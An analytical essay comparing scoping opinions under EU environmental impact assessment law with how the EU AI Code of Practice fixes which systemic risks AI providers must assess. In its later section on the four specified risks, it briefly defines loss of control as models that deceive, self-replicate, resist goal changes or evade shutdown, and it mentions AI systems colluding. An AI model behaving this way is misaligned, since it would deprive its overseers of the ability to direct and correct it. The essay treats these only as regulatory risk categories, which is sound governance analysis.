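# Who decides what gets assessed: scoping opinions in EU environmental impact assessment and the specified systemic risks in the EU's AI Code of Practice

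## What does it mean to scope an assessment, and who takes part under each regime?

Scoping means deciding which effects or risks an assessment will cover, and in how much detail, before any measuring or testing begins. Two sets of European Union rules assign this decision to different parties. The older set governs environmental impact assessment (EIA), the study required before many large building and infrastructure projects. The newer set requires makers of the most capable general-purpose AI models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude, to assess and reduce the large-scale risks those models pose.

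Suppose a company wants to put thirty turbines on a ridge. Before it may build, it has to write a report on how they would affect the surroundings. The report covers birds and noise, because birds may fly into the blades and people in the nearest village may hear the turbines at night. It leaves out radiation, which a report on a nuclear power station would cover at length, because turbines give off none worth studying. Practitioners call the birds and the noise "scoped in" and the radiation "scoped out". The test is whether an effect is likely to be significant.

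Scoping also includes deciding how thoroughly to study each topic. An assessment could cover birds with one spring of counts or two years of radar tracking, but the two methods differ greatly in cost and in how likely they are to detect a migration route.

### Screening comes first

Screening comes before scoping and determines whether a project needs an assessment at all. The content of the report has to be worked out only if it does. Under the European Union's *Directive 2011/92/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011), amended in 2014, projects in Annex I, such as motorways and oil refineries, always need an assessment. For projects in Annex II, such as wind farms, each Member State decides case by case, by setting thresholds, or both. In a case-by-case examination, the company describes the project and its likely significant effects, and the public authority in charge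 then normally has 90 days to decide. The authority must publish the main reasons for its decision, whether or not it requires an assessment.

The Directive calls the company the developer, which means the applicant for authorisation of a private project or the public authority that initiates a public one. The developer prepares the EIA report and must use competent experts. The authority in charge is the competent authority, which the Member State designates to carry out the duties in the Directive. It could be a ministry, an agency or a local council, depending on the country and the project. It must let other public bodies comment if the project concerns their environmental responsibilities or their local and regional powers. These are the consulted authorities, and for the turbines on the ridge they might include a nature conservation agency and the neighbouring municipality. Members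 of the public affected by the project and environmental organisations may also comment before the decision.

These parties come together early if the developer asks the competent authority for a scoping opinion, a written statement of what the EIA report must contain and in how much detail.

### Which AI models need an assessment

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, places its duties on providers. According to the European Commission's guidance, a provider is a company that develops a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. The company can be based anywhere in the world, and offering the model through a download or a cloud service counts as placing it on the market. A firm that adapts someone else's model rarely becomes a provider, because the Commission counts it as one only if the modification uses more than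 a third of the computation that went into training the original.

Most providers need only documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of their training data. Providers of models with systemic risk have heavier duties. Article 3(65) of the Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant effect on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and it must be able to spread at scale.

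High-impact capabilities are hard to measure, so the legislature added a proxy. The law presumes that a model has them once the computation used to train it exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations, or single arithmetic steps (*Article 51*, as reproduced on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation). CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, estimates that GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both exceed this threshold.

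The AI regime's version of screening is deciding whether a model poses systemic risk, and it resembles environmental screening despite the different terms. The compute threshold works like Annex I, as a rule that covers a model without anyone studying it. The Commission also judges individual cases. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets or will meet the threshold, and it may argue in the notification that the model poses no systemic risk. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end. If it disagrees, they apply from the moment the model met the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists.

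Experts and governments have pressed for a different threshold since before the duties began to apply. The independent chairs of the EU's code for these models assumed that about 5 to 15 providers would fall under the systemic-risk rules. In their July 2025 statement, which opens the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass 10^25 within a few years, many of them presumably well behind the leaders. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare their own firms, and that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. A study by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) for the Commission's in-house research service, in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, proposed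 regular reviews.

The Commission can change the threshold by a delegated act, which lets it amend details of a law without reopening the whole text. Article 51 requires it to do so when technology makes that necessary. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), a summary of an internal note, the Commission's priorities for 2026 included a review of the threshold. Two months later, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had still not committed to an update, with tens of models about to cross the threshold.

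The threshold appears to be unchanged. The European Commission gave 10^25 as the current figure in a set of questions and answers last updated on 20 July 2026, but parts of that page are left over from 2025, so the date alone is weak evidence. The Digital Omnibus, the EU's amending regulation of the same month, postponed many of the Act's other duties but left the rules on general-purpose models on schedule, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A provider whose model is a year or two behind the frontier may therefore have to assess risks that are by definition specific to frontier models, unless it persuades the Commission otherwise.

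### The Code of Practice and its signatories

Article 55 of the Act sets out the heavier duties. Providers must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. As CSET observed, the Act does not make clear what "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" means in practice. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, is meant to fill this gap. Two of its chapters deal with transparency and copyright. The third, the Safety and Security Chapter ("the Code" below), deals with systemic risk and requires every signatory to assess four specified risks and look for others.

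The Code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission and the AI Board, where the Member States sit, consider it an adequate tool for showing compliance with the Act. For companies that sign, the Commission focuses its enforcement on whether they keep to the Code. CSET described this benefit as a "presumption of conformity", which puts it rather strongly, since the Code's stated objectives, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, include the caveat that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". A signatory that follows every measure could still have to answer to the Commission under Article 55.

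A provider that does not sign the Code has the same legal duties but a less convenient way of proving that it meets them. The European Commission (2025) expects such a provider to explain how its own measures satisfy the Act, for instance through a gap analysis that compares them with the Code's. The provider may also face more requests for information and for access to its models. The Code's choice of risks therefore has some influence even on companies that never signed it, because the gap analysis compares their measures with ones designed around those risks.

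As of September 2026, the Commission's public list showed 21 companies as signatories to the full Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security Chapter, bringing that chapter's total to 22. Meta, which announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, was not on the list. In October, Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) still listed the same leading signatories.

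A provider with no systemic-risk model may still sign the chapter, so a signature does not show that a company has anything to assess under it. The list of signatories has also shrunk since Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) put the first group at about 26. Companies may withdraw at any time, but the Commission's page does not explain why the list is shorter.

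Providers of general-purpose models deal with the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the office has mostly relied on technical discussions with companies and intends to keep its formal powers for cases where those discussions fall short. The Commission has been able to fine providers only since 2 August 2026, and models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

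The unit that evaluates models is small for the job. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put it at 36 people, while the chairs had called for 100 in the Office's AI safety unit alone. The Commission has nonetheless begun to seek information from companies. Arab 48 reported that it sent requests about safety and security measures in late August and was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies by October. A request does not mean that a company broke the law.

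### Four decisions about scope

Under both regimes, a scope is the result of four decisions, and a different party can make each one, so no single party necessarily controls the scope.

Both regimes have a general list of subjects to assess, written before any particular project or model is considered. For EIA, the EU legislature set the list in Article 3 of the Directive, which names population and human health; biodiversity; land, soil, water, air and climate; material assets, cultural heritage and the landscape; and the interaction between all of these. For AI, the Code's drafters listed the four specified systemic risks.

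Someone then adapts the list to the case. "Biodiversity" narrows to the red kites that nest below the ridge, and "human health" narrows to noise at night, with radiation left out. A general-purpose model isn't tied to one place, but its particular abilities, tools and users may create risks that no general list anticipated.

Deciding how deeply to study each subject is a separate matter. For the wind farm, the choice is between one spring of counting and two years of radar monitoring. For a model, it might be between a multiple-choice test on dangerous biology and a trial in which beginners attempt laboratory work with the model's help. This decision deserves more suspicion than it usually gets, because whoever makes it can keep a subject on the list and still learn almost nothing about it.

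Finally, someone may be able to reopen the scope after it seemed settled. This could matter if surveyors find a rare bat in the second summer, or if users discover that a model on sale for months has an ability its provider never tested.

### What happens at the end of the assessment

One large limit of the comparison is that an EIA informs a public decision. The competent authority examines the developer's report and the comments from the public and other authorities, reaches a reasoned conclusion on the significant effects, and includes that conclusion in its decision on development consent, without which the developer may not proceed.

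Nobody grants consent under the Code. In Commitment 4, signatories undertake to specify their own criteria for acceptable risk, judge the model against them, and decide for themselves whether to go on developing, selling or using it. They must write a Model Report for the AI Office before placing the model on the market, but the Code does not require them to wait for the Office's approval. CSET saw the requirement to define risk levels in advance as a safeguard, because it makes the levels harder to relax just before a release. The safeguard is limited, since a signatory may revise the framework document containing those levels if it records how and why.

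A gap in the scope therefore has different consequences in the two regimes. If the wind farm's report omits bats, the authority still has to decide on the project and can demand supplementary information before it does. A provider that overlooks a risk makes its own release decision on an incomplete assessment, and it has a financial interest in releasing the model. The AI Office can ask questions and the Commission can impose fines, but by then the model may already be on the market.

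## How does a scoping opinion settle the content of an environmental report?

Article 5(1) of *Directive 2011/92/EU* (2011) sets minimum contents for every EIA report, and a scoping opinion cannot reduce them. A developer and a competent authority therefore cannot agree to leave out a required subject.

Every report must include a description of the project, including its site, design and size; its likely significant effects on the environment; the measures the developer plans to take to avoid, reduce or offset the harmful effects; the reasonable alternatives the developer studied, with the main reasons for its choice; and a summary for lay readers. Annex IV adds a longer list, and the developer must supply whatever on it is relevant to the project and to the surroundings it may affect. The list includes the baseline scenario (the present state of the environment and how it would probably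 develop without the project), the combined effects of the project and others nearby, and the methods used for the developer's predictions.

The developer has to look for effects on every factor in Article 3, from human health to the landscape, but the report needs to cover a factor at length only if a significant effect on it is likely. A report on thirty turbines on a dry ridge, for example, might cover water in half a page. An authority may therefore accept that an effect is too small to study, but it cannot excuse the developer from describing alternatives or writing the summary.

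The legislature can lengthen the list, but only slowly. In the explanatory recitals of *Directive 2014/52/EU* (2014), Parliament and the Council wrote that biodiversity, climate change, resource efficiency and disaster risk had become more important in policy and should therefore be important in assessments too. They wanted assessments to cover a project's greenhouse gas emissions, its vulnerability to climate change, the spread of building over open land, the visual impact on historic sites and landscapes, and the project's eventual demolition. Member States had until 16 May 2017 to put the changes into national law. The Commission had published its strategy on soil in September 2006, so soil protection took more than ten years to get from a policy paper into the rules for developers.

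Developers have a good deal of freedom over which alternatives to consider. They must describe the reasonable alternatives they studied, so a company that never considered another site may have little to report. Scoping is a chance to correct this early. *Guidance on Scoping* (Banfi, Lantieri and colleagues, 2017), a handbook written for the Commission, recommends identifying preliminary alternatives at this stage, along with measures to limit the damage. These alternatives can range from a minor adjustment to a complete rethinking of the project. The handbook is only advice and does not necessarily reflect the Commission's views.

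### From the request to the report

The minimum contents leave most practical questions open. For example, the phrase "likely significant effects" does not specify how many nights of noise measurement a village needs. Article 5(2) lets the developer get the authority's answer before paying for surveys.

The developer starts the procedure by asking for a scoping opinion, which the authority must then give. The authority must take into account what the developer has told it about the project, including its location, technical capacity and likely impact on the environment, so the developer gives the first account of what the project might damage.

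According to Banfi and colleagues, the authority may do the scoping itself or comment on a scoping report the developer has drafted. An official who reviews a polished draft is mostly checking the developer's answer to what could go wrong, rather than working it out from scratch, and it is harder to notice a missing subject than a mistake in one the draft covers. For this or similar reasons, independent EIA commissions in the Netherlands and France and panels of experts in Cyprus and Italy can do the scoping on the authority's behalf.

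Before giving its opinion, the authority must consult the authorities referred to in Article 6(1). For the wind farm, the nature conservation agency may know where the kites nest, and the municipality may know of a farmhouse closer to the turbines than the village. Article 5 also requires Member States to ensure, if necessary, that authorities holding relevant information share it with the developer.

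The authority has no matching duty to consult the public at this stage. Residents and environmental groups have a guaranteed right to comment only once the report exists. Many authorities consult them earlier anyway, and Banfi and colleagues recommend doing so because an objection first raised after the developer has submitted the report can cause a long delay. Early consultation also lets a resident who wants the report to cover bats say so before the survey season.

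The Directive sets no template or deadline for the opinion. Banfi and colleagues suggest the opinion should identify the likely significant effects, preliminary alternatives and mitigation measures, the data the developer will need, and possible monitoring arrangements. Their handbook has two checklists to help with this, one with questions about the project and one about its surroundings. They also list setting boundaries in time and space as a benefit of scoping. For the turbines, that means deciding how far from the ridge to look for birds and over how many seasons.

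Once the authority has issued a scoping opinion, the report "shall be based on that opinion", so the developer cannot drop the parts it dislikes. The same sentence of Article 5(1) also requires the report to include whatever the authority may reasonably need to reach a conclusion on the significant effects, given current knowledge and methods of assessment. A developer could therefore follow every line of an opinion and still submit an inadequate report, and the authority may ask for more information later.

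If the developer never asks for a scoping opinion, it settles the scope alone. Banfi and colleagues advise developers to draft a scoping report anyway and circulate it among the environmental and local authorities, but Article 5 does not require this. The authority might then not comment on the scope until it receives the finished report, when a missing season of bird counts could delay the developer by most of a year.

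That risk is the main reason to ask for an opinion. Banfi and colleagues add that scoping saves effort on subjects of little relevance. But an opinion binds the developer and could require more work than planned, so a developer that expects this has some reason not to ask for one.

### Countries that require an opinion every time

Under the last sentence of Article 5(2), Member States may require their authorities to give an opinion whether or not the developer asks for one. In a 2009 study, Banfi and colleagues listed ten that did so: Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Estonia, Hungary, Latvia, Lithuania, Malta, Poland, Romania and Slovakia. All ten joined the EU in 2004 or 2007. Some may have changed their rules since the study.

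"Mandatory" also means different things in different places. According to the handbook, Hungary combines screening and scoping in a preliminary procedure, and the environmental inspectorate determines the content of the report in every case, after consulting the other authorities concerned, including municipalities, as well as organisations and the public.

Poland required a scoping opinion for every Annex II project that the authority had decided to send to assessment, and the authority set the scope in the same decision. For Annex I projects, it required an opinion only if significant cross-border effects were likely. A motorway deep inside Poland could therefore be assessed without one, even though motorways fall under Annex I, which lists the projects that the EU legislature presumes to have significant effects.

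In Croatia, developers chose whether to request a scoping opinion, but if they did, the authority had to consult the public as well as other authorities, which involved more people than the Directive requires. Whether scoping is voluntary or mandatory is therefore a poor guide to how many people can influence the scope.

Hungary and Poland combined screening and scoping. Banfi and colleagues point out that requesting both at once can save a second round of consultation. However, the authority then has to settle the scope when the project may still be vague.

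### The procedure in England

In England, Regulation 15 of the UK Government's *Town and Country Planning (Environmental Impact Assessment) Regulations 2017* fills in much of what Article 5(2) leaves open. Ministers made the regulations to implement the Directive while the UK was an EU member, and they still implement it now that the UK has left. The details below follow the original 2017 text.

Anyone who is "minded to make an EIA application" may ask the local planning authority for a scoping opinion. The request for a new project must include a plan that identifies the land, a brief description of the development's nature, purpose, location and technical capacity, and an explanation of its likely significant effects. The applicant may also include other information. In practice, according to Banfi and colleagues, developers prepare a scoping report and submit it with the request.

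If the request contains too little information, the authority must tell the applicant which points need more. It must also consult the consultation bodies, the English counterpart of the authorities in Article 6(1). In forming its opinion, it must consider the applicant's information, the features of the particular development, the features of that type of development in general, and the parts of the environment likely to be significantly affected. Considering the type of development gives the authority a reason to look beyond the applicant's account. For example, wind farms kill bats in some places, so an authority that knows this can ask about bats even if the applicant didn't mention them.

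The authority has five weeks from receiving the request, unless the applicant agrees in writing to a longer period. If the applicant asked for a screening opinion at the same time, the five weeks start when the authority decides that the project needs an assessment.

If the authority misses the deadline, the applicant may ask the Secretary of State, the responsible government minister, for a "scoping direction" that settles what information the report must contain. The missed deadline does not itself approve the applicant's version of the scope. The applicant may ask for a direction even if it has not sent the extra information the authority requested. This rule protects applicants from an authority that keeps asking questions to gain time, but it also lets an applicant with a poor request go to the minister instead of improving it.

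### An invented opinion for the wind farm

In the invented case of the thirty turbines on the ridge, the developer sends the authority a draft scoping report. The authority consults the nature agency and the municipality, then responds to the draft subject by subject in its opinion.

| Subject | What the developer proposes | What the authority answers | Its reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation | Leave it out | Accepts | No significant effect is likely |
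| Water | Cover it briefly from existing maps | Accepts | The ridge is dry and no stream rises near it |
| Red kites | Count them for one spring | Requires two years, with radar during migration | One spring would miss the autumn migration and could be an unusual year |
| Bats | Leave them out because the ridge is bare | Refuses | The nature agency has records of a roost in a nearby quarry |
| Noise at night | Predict it for the village | Accepts, and adds a farmhouse | The municipality says that people live there all year |
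| Combined effects | Study these turbines alone | Adds a neighbouring wind farm | Birds that avoid one site may fly into the other |

The opinion includes the bats and the farmhouse because the authority had to consult other bodies before giving it. The developer may have left them out unintentionally, having visited the ridge in daylight and seen neither bats nor a light in the farmhouse window.

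Both sides agree to include the kites, but their most consequential disagreement is over how long to survey them. A second year of surveys could delay the whole project, and the developer might reply that eighteen months would be enough. The Directive's only standard for settling this is what the authority may reasonably need, under Article 5(1), and two competent ornithologists could apply it to the same ridge and design different surveys.

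The scoping opinion settles only what the developer must investigate. Once the authority has issued it, the developer has to survey for bats even if it still thinks the ridge is too bare for them, but it remains free to report that it found none.

The last column of the table goes further than the law requires. Article 5(2) does not require an authority to give reasons for a scoping opinion or to publish it, although the authority must do both for a screening decision. An authority could accept the omission of radiation in a single line. That would do no harm here, but omitting bats without explanation would be much less satisfactory.

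### Why the opinion stayed optional

The EU's first EIA Directive dates from 1985. The amending Directive of 1997 gave developers the right to ask for a scoping opinion and let Member States require one in every case. In 2012 the Commission proposed making scoping mandatory, so that the competent authority would determine the scope of every EIA report.

Parliament and the Council did not accept this. Under Recital 30 of the 2014 Directive, the authority issues an opinion "where requested by the developer", and Article 5(2) still leaves the choice to the developer and the individual Member State. The legislators did strengthen the opinion by requiring the report to be based on it, but a developer can still go without one in countries that leave the choice to the developer.

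The recitals give no reason for dropping the Commission's proposal to make scoping mandatory. According to recital 30, scoping should improve the quality of assessments, simplify procedures and streamline decisions, but those benefits would apply equally when a developer hadn't asked for an opinion. The more likely explanation is the division of labour between the EU and its members. Parliament and the Council describe the Directive as a set of minimum requirements that Member States may make stricter, and they acknowledge that national procedures vary. Ten countries had already made scoping mandatory without an EU rule. The others would have had to change their procedures and find the staff to write an opinion for every project.

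The same legislators declined to set a deadline. In recital 36 they asked only that Member States complete each step of an assessment within a reasonable time, depending on the project's nature, complexity, location and size. The Commission has since returned to the question of timing.

### The proposal for a 30-day limit

In December 2025 the European Commission published its *Proposal for a Regulation on speeding-up environmental assessments* (COM(2025) 984). Article 7 would give the competent authority 30 days from the developer's request to issue a scoping opinion. In exceptional cases, where the nature, complexity, location or size of the project required it, the authority could take up to 30 more days, but it would have to give the developer written reasons and a new date. Shorter limits in national law would remain in force. As a regulation rather than a directive, the measure would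 apply directly in every Member State.

The Commission's proposed 30 days is close to England's five weeks, so the length of the period is less of a problem than when it starts. The period for screening would start only once the developer had submitted all the required information, but the period for scoping would start with the request, however little information it contained. Within those 30 days, the authority would also have to consult the nature agency, the municipality and anyone else with responsibilities under Article 6(1). England also counts from receipt of the request, but the developer and the authority can agree on as much extra time as they need.

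Article 7 has no equivalent of the scoping direction either. A developer still waiting on day 61 would have to use whatever administrative or court remedies it had against an authority's failure to act.

Article 4 of the proposal could matter more for the content of an opinion. A wind farm beside a protected bird site may need assessment under both the EIA Directive and the EU's nature laws, and Article 4 would require a single scoping opinion to cover all such assessments. Because the wording does not mention a request from the developer, it might, read literally, make an opinion compulsory for these projects, although the 30 days in Article 7 still run from a request. A compulsory opinion would revive part of the 2012 idea. The Irish law firm McCann FitzGerald, in *The EU's proposal on accelerating environmental assessments*, doubts that such joint procedures will work smoothly. The laws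 require different levels of information and apply different legal tests, so combining them may produce mistakes and give opponents grounds for a challenge.

Article 4 would also let developers use data up to five years old if nothing newer was available and site conditions had not changed substantially. For the kites, the argument could then be about whether an old survey was still good enough, rather than about two new years of radar data.

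The Commission argues that Europe takes too long to approve power grids, renewable energy and housing, and that different national procedures leave developers uncertain. The projects it wants to accelerate include data centres and the large computing sites it calls AI gigafactories, as the European Parliament's *Speeding-up environmental assessments (Omnibus VIII on environmental legislation)* also records. The Commission says the proposal would maintain the existing level of environmental protection.

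Environmental groups replied that a deadline does not give authorities more staff. ECOS's *Better, faster, stronger* (2026), a position paper on critical raw materials, objects that uniform limits ignore differences in the complexity of projects, the sensitivity of sites and the capacity of authorities. It adds that, on the Commission's own evidence, incomplete or poor applications are a leading cause of delay. This matters especially for scoping, because the proposed time limit would run even if the developer's request was poor. The Commission's memorandum, citing Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness, names a lack of administrative capacity as a hurdle to faster permits. The proposal would require Member States to give authorities enough qualified staff, but they may struggle to do so. A hurried authority might also protect itself by asking for every study it can think of, which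 would save it time but cost the developer a great deal.

Parliament's rapporteur, the member who leads its work on the proposal, offered a different solution. She wanted each authority to give the developer a timetable for its project at the start of scoping, based on national standards drawn from comparable projects, according to Changeur in *MEPs seek to improve proposal on assessments required for granting permits*. A small quarry and a nuclear power station would then have different schedules, but developers would still know what to expect.

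The Environment Committee kept part of this idea in the position it adopted on 4 November 2026, by 36 votes to 35 with 11 abstentions. Authorities would have to provide a timetable for the whole procedure when they tell the applicant what the assessment must cover, according to Miljö & Utveckling's *Snabbare miljöprövning vann med en röst*. The rapporteur had wanted the timetable to replace an EU deadline, but the committee combined it with a fixed EU limit of 300 days for the whole assessment.

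The full Parliament voted on 25 November rather than on the indicative date of 19 October. It adopted its position by 367 votes to 268, with 25 abstentions, according to *EP prijal pozíciu k nariadeniu o urýchlení environmentálnych hodnotení* from the Slovak news agency TASR. The overall limit of 300 days would exclude the time the developer needs to write its report, and authorities could extend it by up to 60 days in exceptional cases. Members also wanted Member States to assess their authorities' staffing needs within 12 months and publish the results, which partly answers the complaint about capacity. TASR describes the overall limit as an addition to the Commission's limits for individual steps and mentions no change to the 30 days for scoping.

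By then, much of the dispute was about other parts of the text. Social Democrats and a large part of the liberal Renew group voted against it after the conservative majority added a call to review the EU's bird and habitat laws, according to dpa-AFX's *EU-Parlament befürwortet Lockerung von Umweltvorgaben*. Parliament also wants to exempt some work from assessment altogether, including the maintenance of riverbeds, irrigation channels and existing flood barriers. The European Environmental Bureau's *Weber's EPP continues its crusade against nature, with the far right's help* (2026) attacks these exemptions. They would go further than any deadline, because a project that needs no assessment needs no scoping opinion either.

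The Council announced its position on 30 September in a press release, *Simplification* (2026). According to The Brussels Times' *EU moves to streamline environmental checks for some projects*, the governments want longer limits than the Commission proposed so that authorities can complete every step the law requires. The final limit for scoping opinions could therefore exceed 30 days.

Parliament and the Council can now negotiate the final text. Ireland, which chairs the Council until the end of 2026, hoped for a deal by then, but the European Environmental Bureau expects a provisional agreement in early 2027. Until a regulation enters into force, national law determines how long a developer waits for a scoping opinion, because the EIA Directive sets no deadline.

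## How does the Code of Practice settle which risks a provider assesses?

Under the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a provider works out the scope of its assessment itself, without asking anyone for an opinion. It follows a procedure that the Code's independent chairs and vice-chairs, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, set out in Measure 2.1.

Measure 2.1 has two points, and a signatory must follow both. Under point (1), the open identification process, the signatory looks for systemic risks that its own model might pose. Point (2) adds the four specified systemic risks, regardless of what the signatory finds under point (1). The paper *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) calls this a "two-track approach" in which the four specified risks are a "mandatory floor".

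The Code's four specified risks are a minimum, and Article 55 of the AI Act likewise covers possible systemic risks in general. Readers can easily mistake the four for the whole scope, because tools built around the Code may cover only those. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026), for example, describes a system that sorts 19 public benchmarks under the four risks and shows a score for each. That is a sensible way to organise benchmarks, but good scores on all 19 would give a provider evidence about point (2) only.

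Under point (1), the search starts from five types of risk, including risks to public health and to fundamental rights. These are much broader than the four specified systemic risks, so the search can pick up a danger that has nothing in common with the four. A provider that started from the four would probably look for similar risks, such as other weapons or other kinds of hacking.

### The four specified systemic risks

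Appendix 1.4 defines each of the four in a few lines.

- **CBRN** is the risk that a model helps to bring about a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack or accident. The model might make a weapon much easier to obtain for people who lack the skill, or make an attack much more harmful.
- **Loss of control** is the risk that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Possible causes include deception, self-replication, resistance to having its goals changed, and a model building or improving other AI systems.
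- **Cyber offence** is the risk that a model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, for instance on a power grid, by finding weaknesses in software automatically and writing the code to exploit them. Help with one clumsy scam email would probably fall outside the definition.
- **Harmful manipulation** is the risk that a model enables someone to distort what people believe or do, as part of a strategy aimed at large populations or at powerful decision-makers. Long conversations are a particular concern, as are cases where people cannot tell that anyone is influencing them.

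Only the last definition mentions fundamental rights. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) finds that the four are largely limited to traditional AI safety concerns and barely touch on fundamental rights. Whether a provider assesses discrimination or privacy as a systemic risk therefore depends almost entirely on point (1).

A signatory cannot scope out any of the four specified systemic risks. If its model is trained mainly on legal documents, for example, it must still analyse the CBRN risk before concluding that the risk is low, even if it believes the model would be useless to a chemist. The four risks are like the minimum contents of an EIA report, which a scoping opinion cannot waive.

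### The search for other risks

In the open identification process, the signatory lists risks that could stem from the model and could be systemic, analyses each one, and decides which are systemic.

A signatory's list of risks has to draw on the five types of risk in Appendix 1.1, which match the areas of harm named in Article 3(65), from public health to society as a whole. These types are very broad, so Samwald and colleagues added examples that signatories "will draw upon". The examples include major accidents, public mental health, privacy, non-discrimination, the environment, the welfare of animals and other non-humans, economic security, concentration of power, and illegal or hateful content. A signatory would have trouble explaining why it never considered them, but the wording does not require it to list every one.

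The signatory must also take account of three kinds of information. The first is general research that isn't tied to one model, which it might gather through literature reviews, expert interviews or public surveys. The second is what it knows about its own model and similar ones, including incidents and near misses. The third is anything relevant that the AI Office or the Scientific Panel, the Act's group of independent experts, has communicated. The AI Office can therefore suggest a risk, but under Measure 2.1 the signatory decides how to respond.

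The provider then analyses the nature and sources of each candidate risk. Appendix 1.3 lists 37 possible sources in three groups. Fewer than half are things a model can do, such as persuading people or using software tools. Others are things it tends to do, such as inventing facts or colluding with other AI systems. The rest concern how people release and use it, such as the number of users or how easily someone could remove its safeguards.

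Under a recital on the precautionary principle, signatories should also extrapolate from current rates of adoption and research. A product with few users could therefore still be in scope if its audience is growing quickly.

### Three tests for every other candidate

Appendix 1.2 turns the legal definition of systemic risk into three "essential characteristics". The risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale across the value chain. That chain runs from the provider, through the companies that build products on its model, to the people who use those products.

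*Regulating AI Agents* treats these as the criteria a risk must meet, and the word "essential" supports that reading. Six "contributing characteristics" also inform the decision. A risk weighs more heavily if it grows with the model's capabilities or its reach, develops quickly, triggers other risks, is hard to reverse, or lets a few people cause disproportionate harm. Samwald and colleagues give no formula for combining the six and don't specify how many would be enough.

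The first test will probably rule out the most candidate risks. In the statement that opens the Future of Life Institute's copy of the chapter, the chairs called this test the core of the legal definition. They asked the Commission to make clear that the duties apply only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities". If an older, weaker model can cause the same harm just as easily, a provider has a good argument that the risk isn't systemic.

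The most advanced models keep improving, so an ability that was at the frontier two years ago may be ordinary now. Read literally, this test could exclude a harm that depends on such an ability just as cheap models make the harm more common. Defenders of the test would reply that a duty on a handful of leading companies is poorly suited to a harm that hundreds of models can cause, and that other laws have to deal with it.

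These tests do not apply to the four specified risks. The drafters considered the same characteristics when they drew up the list, and a signatory cannot revisit that choice for its own model. Cyber offence would stay in scope even if much weaker models became as capable of it.

### What a provider must do once it identifies a risk

Identifying a risk commits the signatory to much more work, because it then has to write scenarios of how the harm might come about (Measure 2.2) and run evaluations of the model (Measure 3.2) for that risk. The evaluations could be question sets, simulated attacks, or studies that measure how much better people perform a task with the model's help. They must also include open-ended testing, which might reveal behaviour nobody had thought to test for.

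The signatory then models the risk, tracing the pathways from the model to the harm (Measure 3.3), and estimates how probable and how severe the harm is (Measure 3.4). The estimate can be a number or a label such as "moderate". In most cases, independent external evaluators must also test the model for that risk. A signatory that rejects a candidate risk avoids the cost of this work, so it has a financial reason to apply the three tests strictly.

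Measure 4.1 then requires criteria for deciding whether the risk is acceptable, with stricter rules for the four specified risks. For each of these, the signatory must define systemic risk tiers, which are measurable levels of model capability. At least one tier must lie beyond what the model has reached. For any other risk, the signatory may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. This makes sense for a harm that depends more on how many people use a model than on how capable it is, but it also makes it easier to leave the limit vague.

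METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what such tiers could look like. METR, which evaluates AI models, wrote it as a template for a hypothetical company. Its cyber tier begins when a model can succeed half the time at hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. A November 2025 revision added a second tier at 40 hours. METR also warned that it does not consider the document state of the art or its own recommendation, so the numbers are best read as an illustration of the format.

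The template also shows how much a provider can decide about a risk it must assess. METR's CBRN tier covers only two of the four weapon types, chemical and biological. It leaves out radiological weapons because METR expects them to kill relatively few people, and nuclear weapons because the materials are hard to get. Both reasons are plausible. For harmful manipulation, METR copied the definition, noted that a measurable tier "should be defined", and left the space blank. Persuasion may lack a convenient scale like the hours of expert work used for hacking.

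### How deep the assessment has to go

The Code sets how deeply a provider must assess a risk mostly through two terms defined in its glossary. "Appropriate" means suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk. "State of the art" means the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond the best practice already accepted among providers. Scenarios need only be appropriate in number and detail, whereas evaluations, risk modelling and estimation must be at least state of the art. According to a recital, a provider will often need methods that are at least state of the art unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule the risk out.

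This standard rises as the science improves, without anyone having to amend the Code, but it is less demanding where there is little science. Biologists and security researchers have built many tests for dangerous abilities, so a provider that used a weak one would be easy to criticise. For a harm that few people have studied, the forefront might be a single questionnaire. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) criticises the Code more broadly for giving too little guidance on how to turn its requirements into effective risk management.

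Some more concrete requirements limit how superficial an assessment can be, although the provider still chooses the tests. Testers must be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the people likely to misuse it, and must test it with the kinds of tools and software it will have in real use. The Code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

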